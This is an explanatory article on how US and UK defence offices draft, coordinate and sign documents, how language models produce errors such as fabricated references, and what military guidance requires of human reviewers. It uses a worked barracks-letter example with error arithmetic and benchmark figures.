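# Human review of language model drafts in government and defence documents

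## How official documents are drafted, reviewed and signed, and where language models enter

In human review of language model drafts, a person checks the draft, corrects it, and accepts or rejects it before it becomes an official document. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce new text in response to a request. Since commercial chatbots reached the public in late 2022, civil servants, soldiers, contracting staff and intelligence analysts have begun to use them for letters, memos, summaries and reports. Nearly every rule that permits this requires a person to check the result and take responsibility for it.

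Government offices reviewed each other's drafts long before language models existed. An official paper usually passes through many offices, and each checks for something different. Whether these checks still work when a model writes the first draft depends on what reviewers looked for and what they left to the author.

### One memo, from tasking to signature

Suppose a member of Congress writes to the US Secretary of Defense to ask why repairs to a barracks in their district are a year late. The Department of Defense (DoD), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, sets out a fixed route for the answer in its *Manual for Written Material* (2020).

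A central correspondence division logs the letter under a control number, picks the office that will lead the reply, sets a due date and names the other offices that must see the draft. The standard deadline for answering a letter from a member of Congress is five business days. An office that thinks it was assigned a letter by mistake has 24 hours to appeal. This tasking step helps prevent letters from going unanswered or being answered by the wrong people.

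The lead office then hands the job to an action officer, the staff member who gathers the facts and writes. The officer writes two papers, the reply and a covering action memorandum requesting the Secretary's signature. To draft them, the officer rings the engineers at the base, finds the contract date in a file, and perhaps borrows a paragraph from last year's reply. Drafting was also a check, though nobody listed it as one, because an officer could not explain the delay without either finding out the reason for it or making one up.

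The draft then goes to all the interested offices at once for coordination. If the Secretary will sign the paper, the head of each office or a deputy has to concur or comment. Legislative Affairs sees everything addressed to Congress, and Public Affairs sees anything the press may pick up. Coordination brings in people who know things the drafter does not. A budget office, for example, would notice a promise of money that isn't available. But under the manual, neither an objection nor a failure to reply may delay the package. The lead office attaches any objection and addresses it in the action memorandum, and if an office never answered, it notes the attempt to reach them. Coordination is therefore a weaker check than a long list of offices suggests, because the Secretary can receive a memo that one of the affected offices has not read.

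The General Counsel's office coordinates on any letter that has legal implications, refers to a statute or exposes the department to legal action. Its lawyers check for misread laws and commitments the department has no power to make. The drafting side's own correspondence office also reviews the package for format, clarity of purpose, security markings and completeness, but factual accuracy is not among its listed checks. The process seems to assume that the drafter and the coordinating offices have already verified the facts.

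Standing policy goes through a more extensive version of the same process. Washington Headquarters Services' *Processing DoW Issuances* (2025) divides the route for directives, instructions and manuals into five stages, with a compliance analyst checking drafts against the department's standards before and after outside offices comment. Lawyers may review the text early for legal objections, and a senior lawyer must later find it "legally sufficient". If the document will be public, a separate security office confirms that it is fit for release. Once the lawyers have cleared a draft at the early stage, the action officer may not alter it further without going back to the lawyer who cleared it. This rule matters more now than when people typed every change themselves, because asking a model to "polish" a cleared paragraph alters it, possibly in a dozen small places that are hard to spot.

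Someone then signs the document. Until then, the text is a proposal that any office can change. The signature makes it an act of the department that other people may rely on, and gives them a named person to go to if it is wrong. Working in the office does not by itself give someone authority to sign. In the Marine Corps, a commander delegates that authority in writing, and a draft directive passes through every affected staff section before anyone uses it, according to the Semper Admin Portal's *Directives Management*, a page of administrative guidance for Marines. Signers seldom write what they sign and often could not verify each line, so they rely on others to have found the facts and on people who know the subject to have reviewed them.

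### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the request and the text so far to calculate the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on billions of numerical settings, which are adjusted in training, first to predict real text well and then to produce answers that people or automated graders rate highly. The settings store much factual knowledge, so a model can answer many questions correctly without being given a document. However, they do not reliably record which document a fact came from.

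The software usually picks each token partly at random, favouring the more probable ones. A different pick early in a paragraph can change the rest of it, so two officers who type the same request will often get different drafts, as will one officer who asks twice. Drafts can also differ over time because suppliers replace models with newer versions, and because a model connected to the web will find different pages from week to week.

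US guidance calls this behaviour "non-deterministic", but does not always identify correctly which systems show it. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026), which oversees the federal rules on classified and controlled information, lists it as a trait of "open" AI systems that keep taking in new data. It classes pre-trained models that receive no updates as "closed" systems, whose output it describes as consistent for identical inputs. But a language model that has not been updated for a year will still vary its answers if the software uses random sampling to choose words. An office therefore cannot check the output of a standard request once and then trust what the same request produces next month.

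A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is a statement, figure or source that a model invents and presents as real. If a model is asked to explain the delay in the barracks letter without being given the file, it may well write that supply shortages and contractor staffing held up the work, because letters of this kind often contain such reasons. The explanation might be true, but the tone doesn't show whether it is, because the same process produces both correct and fabricated sentences. References are especially prone to fabrication. The format of a regulation number or report title is regular and easy to reproduce, but the particular digits are arbitrary, so a model can get them wrong even when the format is perfect. The Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform* warns Marines about invented references, miscounts and misquotations.

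### Retrieval

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of documents for passages that match the request and gives the model the best matches along with the question before it writes its answer. The collection can be a single uploaded file or a whole library. In June 2026 the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026) began moving a search tool with more than 50,000 defence policy documents onto the department's common AI platform.

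Retrieval helps because copying a date from a page is easier for a model than reproducing it from training. It also gives the reviewer a source to check the draft against. Errors can still occur in several ways. The search may return the wrong passage. If a library held both the 2020 correspondence manual and the 2010 edition it replaced, the search could return the older rule, and the model would then mislead the reader while quoting a real document accurately. If the collection has no answer, the model may fill the gap from its training without indicating that it has done so. It may also merge two passages, drop an "except" or an "unless", or cite a genuine source for a claim that the source does not support. The source itself may also be wrong.

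There is no public figure for how much retrieval reduces fabrication on the department's own platform. In the launch announcement, issued under the department's newer name, the War Department (2025) wrote that using retrieval and links to Google Search makes outputs reliable and "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", but did not say by how much. Six weeks later, in *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), the Marine Corps told users of the same platform to verify any output before official use.

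### Classified, controlled and otherwise restricted

The information a drafter may put into a model depends on its sensitivity. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 sets three levels of classification. Information is Confidential if its unauthorised release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave.

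Controlled unclassified information (CUI), which law or policy requires the government to protect, ranks below these. A DoD security course for 2026 lists personal data, health data, payroll details, and companies' proprietary data as examples. The barracks letter would probably count as CUI if it quoted the contractor's confidential costs.

Only an original classification authority, an official specifically empowered to do so, can make the first decision that information is classified and at what level. Everyone else who writes with classified material does derivative classification, which means carrying the existing decisions over into the new document. An officer who takes a sentence from a Secret paragraph marks the new paragraph Secret, and must do the same when a language model has paraphrased the sentence.

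A contracting officer is the official with legal authority to sign, change or end a US government contract, so a mistake in a document the officer signs can bind the government to pay. Finished intelligence is an assessment that analysts have completed, reviewers have cleared and an agency has released to the people who use it, unlike the raw reports it is based on.

### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the Defense Department's common platform for commercial language models. It opened on 9 December 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini for Government, for a workforce of about three million military members, civilians and contractors. On 31 August 2026 the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government. Lopez noted in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that users could now get "a first, second and third opinion". This is convenient but does not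 replace checking the source, since three models can repeat the same error.

Officials had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the plan failed in a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to allow any lawful use. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which a federal judge ruled illegal in August 2026.

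The platform is mainly for paperwork. Officials told reporters they do not want to use its models for combat, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The department's release described ChatGPT Mil as a tool for "document-heavy unclassified work" in planning, policy, logistics and administration. One defence official preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text. By September 2026 a senior official had cited a week with more than 2 million users, Graham reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026).

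All three products may process CUI. They run in an environment separate from the companies' public services and hold the department's Impact Level 5 authorisation, its highest for sensitive unclassified data. That authorisation covers the security of the hosting, not the accuracy of drafts. Staff may not use ordinary public chatbots for CUI. The Air Force JAG Corps' *Large Language Models*, an article for military lawyers, cites an existing rule that staff may handle CUI only on department systems or approved contractor systems.

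Classified information is not allowed on GenAI.mil. In May 2026 the department agreed with technology companies to put models on its classified networks, but Obis (2026), in *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, could not say when the models would arrive.

The rules on personal data are unsettled. The Marine Corps order of January 2026 barred personally identifiable information and protected health information, although the department's own training counts both as kinds of CUI. The Semper Admin Portal now lists 36 categories of personal data that the platform may process, including Social Security numbers, under an authorisation that the portal's staff received on 29 November 2026. The page does not name the office that issued the authorisation. The list includes "medical information", but protected health information remains barred, so a Marine drafting a memo about an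 injured colleague must first make a fine distinction between the two.

### Where a sentence came from

In the barracks case, the action officer is the obvious user of a model, which can turn a request into a reply in seconds. Coordinating offices can also use one later in the process. The portal's suggested uses for Marines include summarising long documents, comparing several of them and proofreading, which is much of what a coordinating office does with a draft from elsewhere. One model may write the letter, and another may prepare the summary that a busy deputy reads before concurring.

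When officers wrote their own drafts, a lawyer who doubted a line in the letter could phone the action officer and learn that the reason for the delay came from the engineers on Tuesday and the statute from last year's reply. Human drafters also guess, forget and copy old mistakes, but there was someone to ask, and usually a file. An officer who pastes in a model's draft knows no more about where its sentences came from than later readers do. If asked for a source, the model generates more text, which may also be fabricated. Retrieval can link some sentences to their sources, but this helps only when someone opens the reference.

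The reviewer of a model draft does not know where each sentence came from, as a human author more or less would. How much of this does the reviewer need to work out before signing, and are current reviewers able to do it?

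## What a reviewer has to check, and what the checking costs

An instruction to "verify the output" covers at least eight jobs, and few people can do all of them. The US Energy Department has written a list of checks for its staff, but reviewers without one have to work out their own. It makes sense to start with the simplest checks, because a reviewer who finds that a source does not exist doesn't need to check whether it supports the sentence.

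| Check | Expertise it takes | Access it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Does each cited source exist? | Very little | A library, the issuing office's website, internal files |
| Does the source say what the draft says? | Enough knowledge of the field to read the source properly | The full text, in the right edition |
| Are figures, names and dates right? | Arithmetic and patience | The original record, such as a contract file or ledger |
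| What has the draft left out? | Close knowledge of the case | The whole file, and the people who worked on it |
| Does the reasoning hold? | Subject knowledge and practice in analysis | The evidence behind each step |
| Does the text comply with law and policy? | A lawyer or policy specialist | Current statutes, regulations and delegations of authority |
| Does it carry the right markings? | Training in marking, including derivative classification for classified text | The markings on every source, and clearance to read them |
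| Did the reviewers record what they checked? | None in particular | The request, the model's name, the sources and the reviewers' notes |

Most of these people are already on the barracks letter's review route. The engineers can notice an omission, and the General Counsel's office can catch a misread statute. No reviewing office is assigned to check sources and figures, so the action officer has to do it, and used to do much of it in the course of writing the letter.

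### How fluent text hides each fault

A colleague's wording often shows when they are unsure of a fact, but a reviewer cannot take a language model's confident tone as a sign that it is right. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models short puzzles that most people can solve, then used one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, to sort the wrong answers. OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 7% of the cases they failed, Google's in 14% and Anthropic's in 39%. The researchers did not label the correct answers in the same way, so the figures cannot show whether hedged answers are more likely to be wrong.

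Readers tend to take a well-formatted reference as evidence that somebody looked it up, and invented references have appeared in published government documents. The reviewer has to open the source, preferably on the issuing office's own site. Searching for the title is not enough, because a search usually turns up something similar. A real document number can also appear with the wrong title or belong to an edition that the department has since replaced.

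People check a citation less carefully once they know the source is real. Suppose a barracks contract lets the contractor request more time if materials run short, and the draft says "the contractor received an extension because of material shortages", with a correct link to the contract. The contract mentions the contractor, the extension and the shortages, but nobody granted an extension. A reviewer who only checks that the link opens the right document will approve the sentence. To catch the error, the reviewer has to read the clause and notice that it only lets the contractor request an extension.

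A sentence can be grammatical and still contain a wrong date, which may be close to the right one. In 40% of the failed cases that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Reviewers who only ask whether a figure looks about right will approve mistakes like these. They need to compare each figure with the record, redo any sums, and check that a cost given in the text matches the one in the table.

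Nothing in a draft shows what it has left out. If the engineers found mould in the barracks and the draft does not mention it, the text can still read coherently, and a reviewer could verify every sentence without learning about the mould. To catch omissions, reviewers can list what a full answer should contain before opening the draft, or show the draft to the people it describes. The Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes for Congress, and its *Reporting Standards for Performance Audits* include requirements for obtaining the views of the officials responsible.

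Words like "therefore" and "as a result" make faulty reasoning hard to notice, because they suggest a connection whether or not there is one. The conclusion may not follow from the model's own working. Kelly and colleagues found 132 failures on simple text procedures, most of them by the smallest models. In 42 of these, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different one. A reviewer who follows the working and agrees with it could easily miss the change. In 8% of all wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of the puzzle instead of the one it was given, or accepted a false premise. A similar error in an office might be a letter explaining why military construction tends to run late, when the member of Congress had asked about one building.

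A sentence that sounds merely polite can contain a legal fault. For example, "The department will complete the repairs by June" is a commitment, and the drafting office may have neither the money nor the authority to make it. Models also reproduce standard legal phrasing easily, so a passage can read as if a lawyer wrote it and still rely on a repealed rule.

Markings get lost in paraphrase. An officer who copies a sentence from a marked paragraph usually sees the mark. When a model combines four paragraphs into one sentence, the reviewer has to trace that sentence back to all four to know what marking it needs, and a reviewer who lacks access to any of them cannot do this.

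A finished memo doesn't show whether anyone checked it. A useful record would include the request, the model and date, which claims each person verified against which source, and what they changed. Nobody can reconstruct this later by running the request again. GAO's standards cover what auditors do if they discover after publishing a report that their evidence was insufficient. Without a record, an office in that position would have to check the whole document again.

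### The arithmetic of one full check

Suppose the member of Congress is unhappy with the letter and asks for a ten-page report on barracks repairs, which a model drafts. Let N be the number of claims that somebody could check, p the chance that any one of them is wrong, and d the share of errors that a reviewer catches. The draft starts with N·p errors on average. The reviewer misses a share 1 − d of them, so the number expected to remain is

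N·p·(1 − d)

The chance that a particular claim is wrong and stays wrong is p(1 − d), which makes the chance that it is sound after review 1 − p(1 − d). If errors occur independently of each other, the chance that all N claims are sound is that figure raised to the power N. The chance that at least one error survives is therefore

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^N

In an example with invented numbers, a report has 120 claims, 2% of claims are wrong on average, and the reviewer catches 80% of errors. Before review, the draft contains 2.4 errors on average and has a 91% chance of containing at least one. After review, an average of 0.48 errors remain, and 38% of such reports would still go out with at least one error.

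If each claim takes three minutes to check, also an invented figure, the full check takes six hours. Whether the model saves time depends on how long the work would have taken without it. If an officer would have needed 16 hours to research and write the report, the office still saves more than a working day, but if the officer could have written it in five hours, the office has lost time. People notice the time saved in drafting because it comes before the checking, which is often done by an engineer or lawyer whose time is scarcer than the drafter's.

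Cutting the report from 120 claims to 60 reduces the checking time to three hours and the chance of a surviving error to 21%. Links to the exact page of each source can also save time. If they reduced the time per claim to one minute, a reviewer could check all 120 claims in two hours.

Errors in real drafts often cluster, which the formula ignores. If the system retrieved a superseded manual, every claim that relies on it may be wrong. For the same average number of errors, clustering makes an error-free report more likely, but reports that do contain errors contain more of them on average. The formula leaves out omissions, because N counts only claims that can be checked. It also gives a wrong middle initial the same weight as a wrong cost estimate, though the cost estimate matters more to members of Congress.

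### A second reviewer

If a second person checks the same 120 claims and misses errors independently of the first, the share of errors that both miss is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, down from 0.2 with one reviewer. The chance that any error survives falls from 38% to about 9%. The second check takes another six hours.

Two reviewers are seldom independent. They usually work from the same file, so if the file has the wrong contract date, both will confirm it. The second reviewer may see the first one's initials and read faster. Both may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Even two strangers who never discuss the report tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to see than others.

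The effect can be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that four-fifths of the errors are easy to spot, such as wrong dates, and each reviewer catches 95% of them. The other fifth are hard, such as a source that does not quite support its sentence, and each reviewer catches only 20%. Each reviewer still catches 80% overall, but together they miss 13% of the errors instead of 4%, because most of the hard ones get past both. The chance that at least one error survives is 27% rather than 9%. An office would probably gain more by giving the second reviewer a different job, such as having an engineer look for omissions while the action officer checks the sources.

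An office can roughly estimate how many errors two reviewers both missed if they work separately. Suppose one reviewer finds 10 errors in a batch of reports, the other finds 8, and 6 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 6 of the first one's 10, which suggests a catch rate of 60%. If those 8 errors are 60% of the total, there are about 13. The two reviewers found 12 between them, so perhaps one is left. The estimate is too low when both reviewers miss the same hard errors, because their lists then overlap too much.

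Using another model as the second reviewer has the same problem. Kelly and colleagues wrote their puzzles in groups of four close variants, and different models often failed the same variant. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one.

People and models differ more. Models tended to do better on the types of puzzle that people did worse on, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right, while the models did poorly at counting objects in pictures, which people found easy. This suggests that some of the checking could be left to software, and that a person adds something a second model would not, though puzzles about coffee mugs are quite different from contract files.

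### Checking a sample

A busy office might check only 30 of the 120 claims, chosen at random. If the report contains two errors, the chance that both fall outside the sample is 90/120 × 89/119, or 56%. A reviewer who recognises every error in the sample would therefore find neither error 56% of the time, and one who recognises 80% would find neither 64% of the time. The sample would need to include 117 of the 120 claims to have a 95% chance of containing both errors.

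Sampling is better suited to estimating how often an office's drafts go wrong. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people who may use AI, gives the standard formula for a different purpose. If n independent trials produce no failures, then with 95% confidence the true failure rate is no higher than 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Showing that a rate is below 10% therefore takes 29 trials without a failure, and showing that no more than 2% of claims are wrong takes 149 checks without an error, more than the number of claims in the barracks report.

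An office could collect those checks across many drafts and use the results to decide which kinds of document need a full review, but not to clear a particular report. For a single document, a reasonable compromise is to check every claim that would do real damage if wrong, such as costs, commitments and legal statements, and to sample the rest. The office should then say that it checked only a sample of the other claims.

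### How often current models guess, and how consistent they are

All these results depend on p, the error rate per claim, and the best-known tests of current models measure other things.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions in fields such as law, health and business, and lets them decline to answer. The models must rely on memory, without search tools or supplied documents (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer.

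This rate varies widely among the leading models of late 2026. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium reasoning effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rate, 4%. The rate can also change sharply between versions of a model. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort. The firm removed the easiest questions from the test in October, so September's figures are not directly comparable with later ones.

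Claude Fable 5.2's results show how much this rate differs from an ordinary error rate. At maximum effort it answers 79% of the questions correctly, the best result of any model. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it must get about 12% of the questions wrong. Those wrong answers make up roughly 57% of the 21% it fails to answer correctly, and that share is its hallucination rate. It does not mean that 57% of the claims in a Fable draft are false. The 12% does not carry over to documents either, because the questions are hard and the model must answer them from memory, whereas a memo consists largely of facts from a file that the drafter can supply.

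Kelly and colleagues tested whether a model that can do a task does it every time. They ran each of their 544 puzzles six times on each model, without tools. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to be right on all 16 attempts, four at each of the four variants in a group, the average fell to 85.8%. This stricter test turned small differences between models into large ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29.4 points behind when every attempt had to succeed (63.0% against 92.4%). The formula for surviving errors compounds in the same way.

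Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from puzzles that a model failed every time, and half from puzzles that it sometimes got right. These results also don't give an error rate per claim, because the researchers chose puzzles that at least one model had already failed. In addition, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, and few memos require reading images. On text-only puzzles, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%, counting a puzzle as solved only if every attempt succeeded.

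OpenAI's own figures do not show how many errors a reviewer should expect. The company ran one factual test on conversations that users had flagged for errors, and it warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the results "should not be interpreted as hallucination rates observed in production". The test also counts responses that contain any error, rather than individual claims. According to Forlini's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the launch announcement for the same model gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% and then back to 4.2% in little more than a day. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card did not give the number of test items.

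Aigazine, a technology news site, reported from an OpenAI system card that about 0.8% of the claims made by GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older model, were incorrect on prompts designed to resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Even so, 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. With a per-claim error rate of 0.8% instead of 2%, the unreviewed report in the barracks example would have a 62% chance of containing an error, and one review would reduce this to 17%. The 0.8% figure is second-hand, and another model graded the chat conversations it came from, so it is at best a hint about error rates in official reports.

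An office can get a better estimate of its drafts' error rate from its own records. If reviewers find 16 errors in 1,000 claims, and tests with planted errors show that they catch 80%, then about 2% of the claims in its drafts are wrong.

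## What military guidance asks of the person who uses a draft

The US military's public rules on language models instruct users to verify the output and hold them responsible for the result. The rules set no limit on how many errors may remain in a draft, and few name the checks a reviewer should make. Their wording has changed in small steps since 2023, and some of those changes would matter to an action officer with five days to answer a letter about a barracks.

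### The first texts, 2023

In September 2023 Jane Rathbun, the Navy's acting chief information officer, issued a memo on language models. Federal News Network reported that Rathbun wanted a thorough human review that used critical thinking to catch fabrications. Users were to proofread and fact-check both their prompts and the model's output, check that sources were credible, correct inaccuracies and look for intellectual property problems.

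This is still the fullest list of checks in any of the general US military texts. It covers sources and facts and touches on law. As reported, it does not cover omissions, security markings in the finished text, or recording what the reviewer did.

Rathbun also made an organisation's leaders accountable for violations and unintended consequences from their people's use of the models. Later texts put more weight on the individual user. In 2023, though, many offices were still deciding whether to allow the tools at all. Rathbun did not recommend commercial chatbots for operational use until the Navy had worked out security controls, and the Space Force had banned generative AI from work publications, even when the input was public information.

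The Defense Department followed in October 2023 with interim guidance, which it kept internal. A spokesperson summarised four points for DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI*. The department's services and agencies should manage the risks of each use instead of banning the tools. Staff could enter only information approved for public release into public chatbots. Everyone was accountable for outcomes and decisions reached with a model's help, and users were "advised to verify and cross-check all outputs". The department also "encouraged" labels on documents that a model had helped to write.

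Those verbs are mild for a duty that people would be held accountable for. "Cross-check" at least implies comparing the draft with something else rather than just rereading it. The department had documents in mind from the start. Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo, who led the task force behind the guidance, told DefenseScoop that public models could be useful for first drafts.

### How the Army and the Marine Corps worded the duty

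In the background section of the U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (27 June 2024), Leonel Garciga, the chief information officer, wrote that the tools need a "robust review process" because they can fabricate information. He wrote that this process "may include" human critical thinking, so a review without a person would satisfy the sentence if it is read literally.

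The memo sets out users' duties later, in stricter terms. Users "should distrust and verify all outputs prior to use". They are "not inherently responsible" for what a tool produces, but they are solely responsible for accepting it, and they are responsible for products and decisions made with its help. A soldier is therefore not at fault if a model generates a nonexistent regulation number, but is at fault for putting that number in a memo.

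The Army did not define the moment of acceptance, although much depends on it. The memo tells system owners to make sure that users can accept or reject an output, but in a chat window accepting may only mean copying and pasting. The words "products and decisions" also apply to people other than the drafter. A deputy who concurs with the barracks letter after reading only a model's summary has made a decision with a model's assistance and is responsible for it under the same sentence.

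Two weeks later, on 12 July 2024, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issued the *Guidelines and Guardrails* memo for generative AI. Only authorised staff can obtain it, by written request. CDAO (2024) said the memo helps components find and address risks as they buy, build and deploy the tools. According to the unofficial *EDD RAI Compliance Brief*, it has seven categories, and its guidelines are best practices while its guardrails are requirements. In December the office published a toolkit for putting the memo into effect, announced in CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). The public descriptions are about managing the risks of tools and do not show whether the memo sets any standard for checking a draft. It probably addresses this, because the department's later instruction on public affairs cites it as one basis for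 verifying information before release.

After 16 months of studies and experiments, the US Department of Defense decided that it had enough guardrails to adopt generative AI widely, according to Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon domesticated the chatbot* (2024).

*United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (4 December 2024) follows the Army's text closely, often sentence by sentence, so the differences are easy to see.

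The Marines kept "should distrust and verify all outputs prior to use" word for word. They dropped the assurance that users are not inherently responsible for a tool's output, and wrote instead that users are responsible once they have accepted it. They also replaced the "robust review process" with continuous testing and evaluation by developers and system owners, to ensure that outputs meet "reasonable expectations". This testing can show that a tool is good enough to field, but not whether the contract date in a particular letter is right.

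The Marine guidance is stricter about labels than the earlier Army guidance. Army users "should label" any document that a model wrote in whole or in part, while Marine users are "responsible for labeling" it. The Marine guidance is also firmer about labeling than about verification. Both services let users decide whether to add a citation as well, depending on how much transparency matters in the case.

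For the barracks letter, a label would be most useful during coordination. A lawyer who sees it knows to open the references instead of assuming that the action officer found them. But neither service prescribed the label's wording or said whether it should stay on the letter that goes to Congress. A label also doesn't show whether anyone has checked the draft, and if most documents carry one, reviewers will probably stop noticing it.

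The Army and the Marine Corps both discourage commands from banning the tools. The Army tells commands to develop governance processes that weigh benefits against risks. The Marine Corps also recommends that commands define standards for their own fields of work.

### The message on GenAI.mil

Arroyo (2025) reported in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's December 2025 memo launching GenAI.mil listed writing documents among the platform's uses. The Marine Corps order on the platform, signed on 21 January 2026, covers the duty to check output in two sentences. All personnel "are responsible for critically evaluating and verifying any output" before using it for official purposes, and the user is accountable for any products derived from the system.

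The order no longer uses the words "should" or "distrust". It makes clearer when the check is needed, since a Marine may read an unverified summary for their own orientation but may not put it into a memo. It does not list what to check or mention labels. The labelling duty still seems to apply, but a Marine has to follow two references to find it. The order cites the U.S. Marine Corps' *Communicating the Release of USMC Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a message announcing the December 2024 guidance, which contains the duty.

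### Public affairs: a plan before the first draft

The most detailed of the US texts, the Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), applies only to official communication with the public, including news releases, articles and social media. The instruction has been in force since 28 July 2025. It would cover a paragraph about the late barracks repairs in a press release, but not the same paragraph in the letter to Congress.

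Before a component uses generative AI to write something for the public, it must have a plan for overseeing and approving the output. The plan has to settle who will review the text and how the component will tell readers about the AI. Reviewers then verify, before release, that the text is appropriate to publish. The instruction offers three criteria:

- the text attributes statements to the right person or organisation;
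- the information reflects sources that people generally consider authoritative on the topic;
- more current sources have not proven it inaccurate or outdated.

The third test is weak by itself. If a model invents a completion date for the barracks, no source will contradict it, because nobody has published one. The second test would catch the error, since the invented date has no source. However, the department introduced the tests with "may include, as applicable", so a component could write a plan that omits the second.

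A decision matrix restates these requirements as questions. One is whether somebody can verify that the output is appropriate for release. If nobody can, the component may not release it. No other text in this group forbids using a draft because nobody can check it. Components may write their own matrix, but it can only be stricter.

Staff must tell the public when generative AI created content central to the product, and should consider doing so when AI only edited the text for readability. They must always give notice if readers might otherwise misunderstand, or if the text appears under a person's name. The matrix for these notices has separate rows for national security matters, routine communication and templated communication, but the rules are the same in every row.

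A notice must describe the extent of the AI use and state that staff reviewed the information. Staff record both facts in the file's metadata and must be able to identify the AI-written elements if asked. This is stronger proof than a label because the office must keep track of which passages came from the model. However, staff do not have to record the reviewer's name in the metadata or list the claims that the reviewer compared with a source. The department's sample notice says that staff checked for "appropriateness and compliance" but does not mention accuracy.

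In July 2026 the National Guard Bureau issued its own AI memo for public affairs staff. According to *NGB Releases AI Guidance for Public Affairs* (Peck, 2026), using AI does not change their responsibility for the accuracy, authenticity and appropriateness of what they release. The bureau planned to send the memo to Guard units, which could consider working it into their own procedures.

### Prompts and outputs as records

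*Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management*, a U.S. Army memo from August 2025, requires owners of AI systems to capture prompts, outputs and the exchanges between them, decide which of these count as official records, and document their reasons. If the barracks letter turns out to be wrong, an investigator who wants to know what the action officer typed into the model is then more likely to be able to find out. Members of the public can also request the official records under the Freedom of Information Act.

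The memo is not entirely consistent. One paragraph tells owners to retain all user interactions as official records, while the next treats them as potential records that someone has to assess.

A saved conversation would show whether the officer uploaded the contract file or only asked the model to explain the delay. It would not show whether the officer later phoned the engineers or opened the contract, because those checks happen outside the system. The duty to keep conversations falls on system owners, so a user who wants evidence of a careful review has to create it separately. The memo applies only to Army organisations and predates the department-wide GenAI.mil, so it does not settle who must keep what soldiers type there.

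### The British rule

The United Kingdom started with the organisation rather than the person using the draft. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is a directive for any defence project that uses AI, from weapons to office systems. Unlike the Army and Marine texts, it defines "must" as marking a compulsory requirement and "should" as marking recommended good practice. Under those definitions, the American "should distrust and verify" would be only a recommendation.

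One compulsory rule is that any product made with the help of AI, including a document, must clearly say so. For high-risk products, the official who owns the risk of decisions based on the product should have access to information on how the AI was developed, used and assured. When a system gives advice, staff should identify alternative sources of information and where they come from, which would give a reviewer something to compare the draft with.

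Most everyday drafting probably falls outside these rules. The directive excludes common office tools, giving Microsoft's Copilot as the example, when the resulting material is low-risk. A footnote adds that users remain responsible for using such software properly, "including maintaining security and checking the output". An official who uses Copilot to answer an MP's question about a barracks would first have to judge whether the reply is low-risk. If it is, the footnote's mention of "checking the output" is the only instruction on review.

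Within its scope, the ministry spreads responsibility more widely than the American services do. An AI system's operator shares responsibility for its behaviour with others, and managers must identify who answers for each contributing factor, such as the quality of training data. Every major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and all had done so by 2025, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* (2025). The ministry also rates each use of AI for ethical risk. An organisation can approve minor and moderate risks itself, but the highest go to the ministry's Second Permanent Under-Secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. Each approval covers the use of a system and is not repeated for every document it produces.

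The directive also discloses its own use of AI. According to a note at the end of the foreword, an "AI/Human partnership" supported the cover page and the foreword, and humans alone wrote and reviewed the rest. The note satisfies the rule on disclosure but does not identify who checked the two parts that AI helped to write.

### No general rule on checking drafts in 2026

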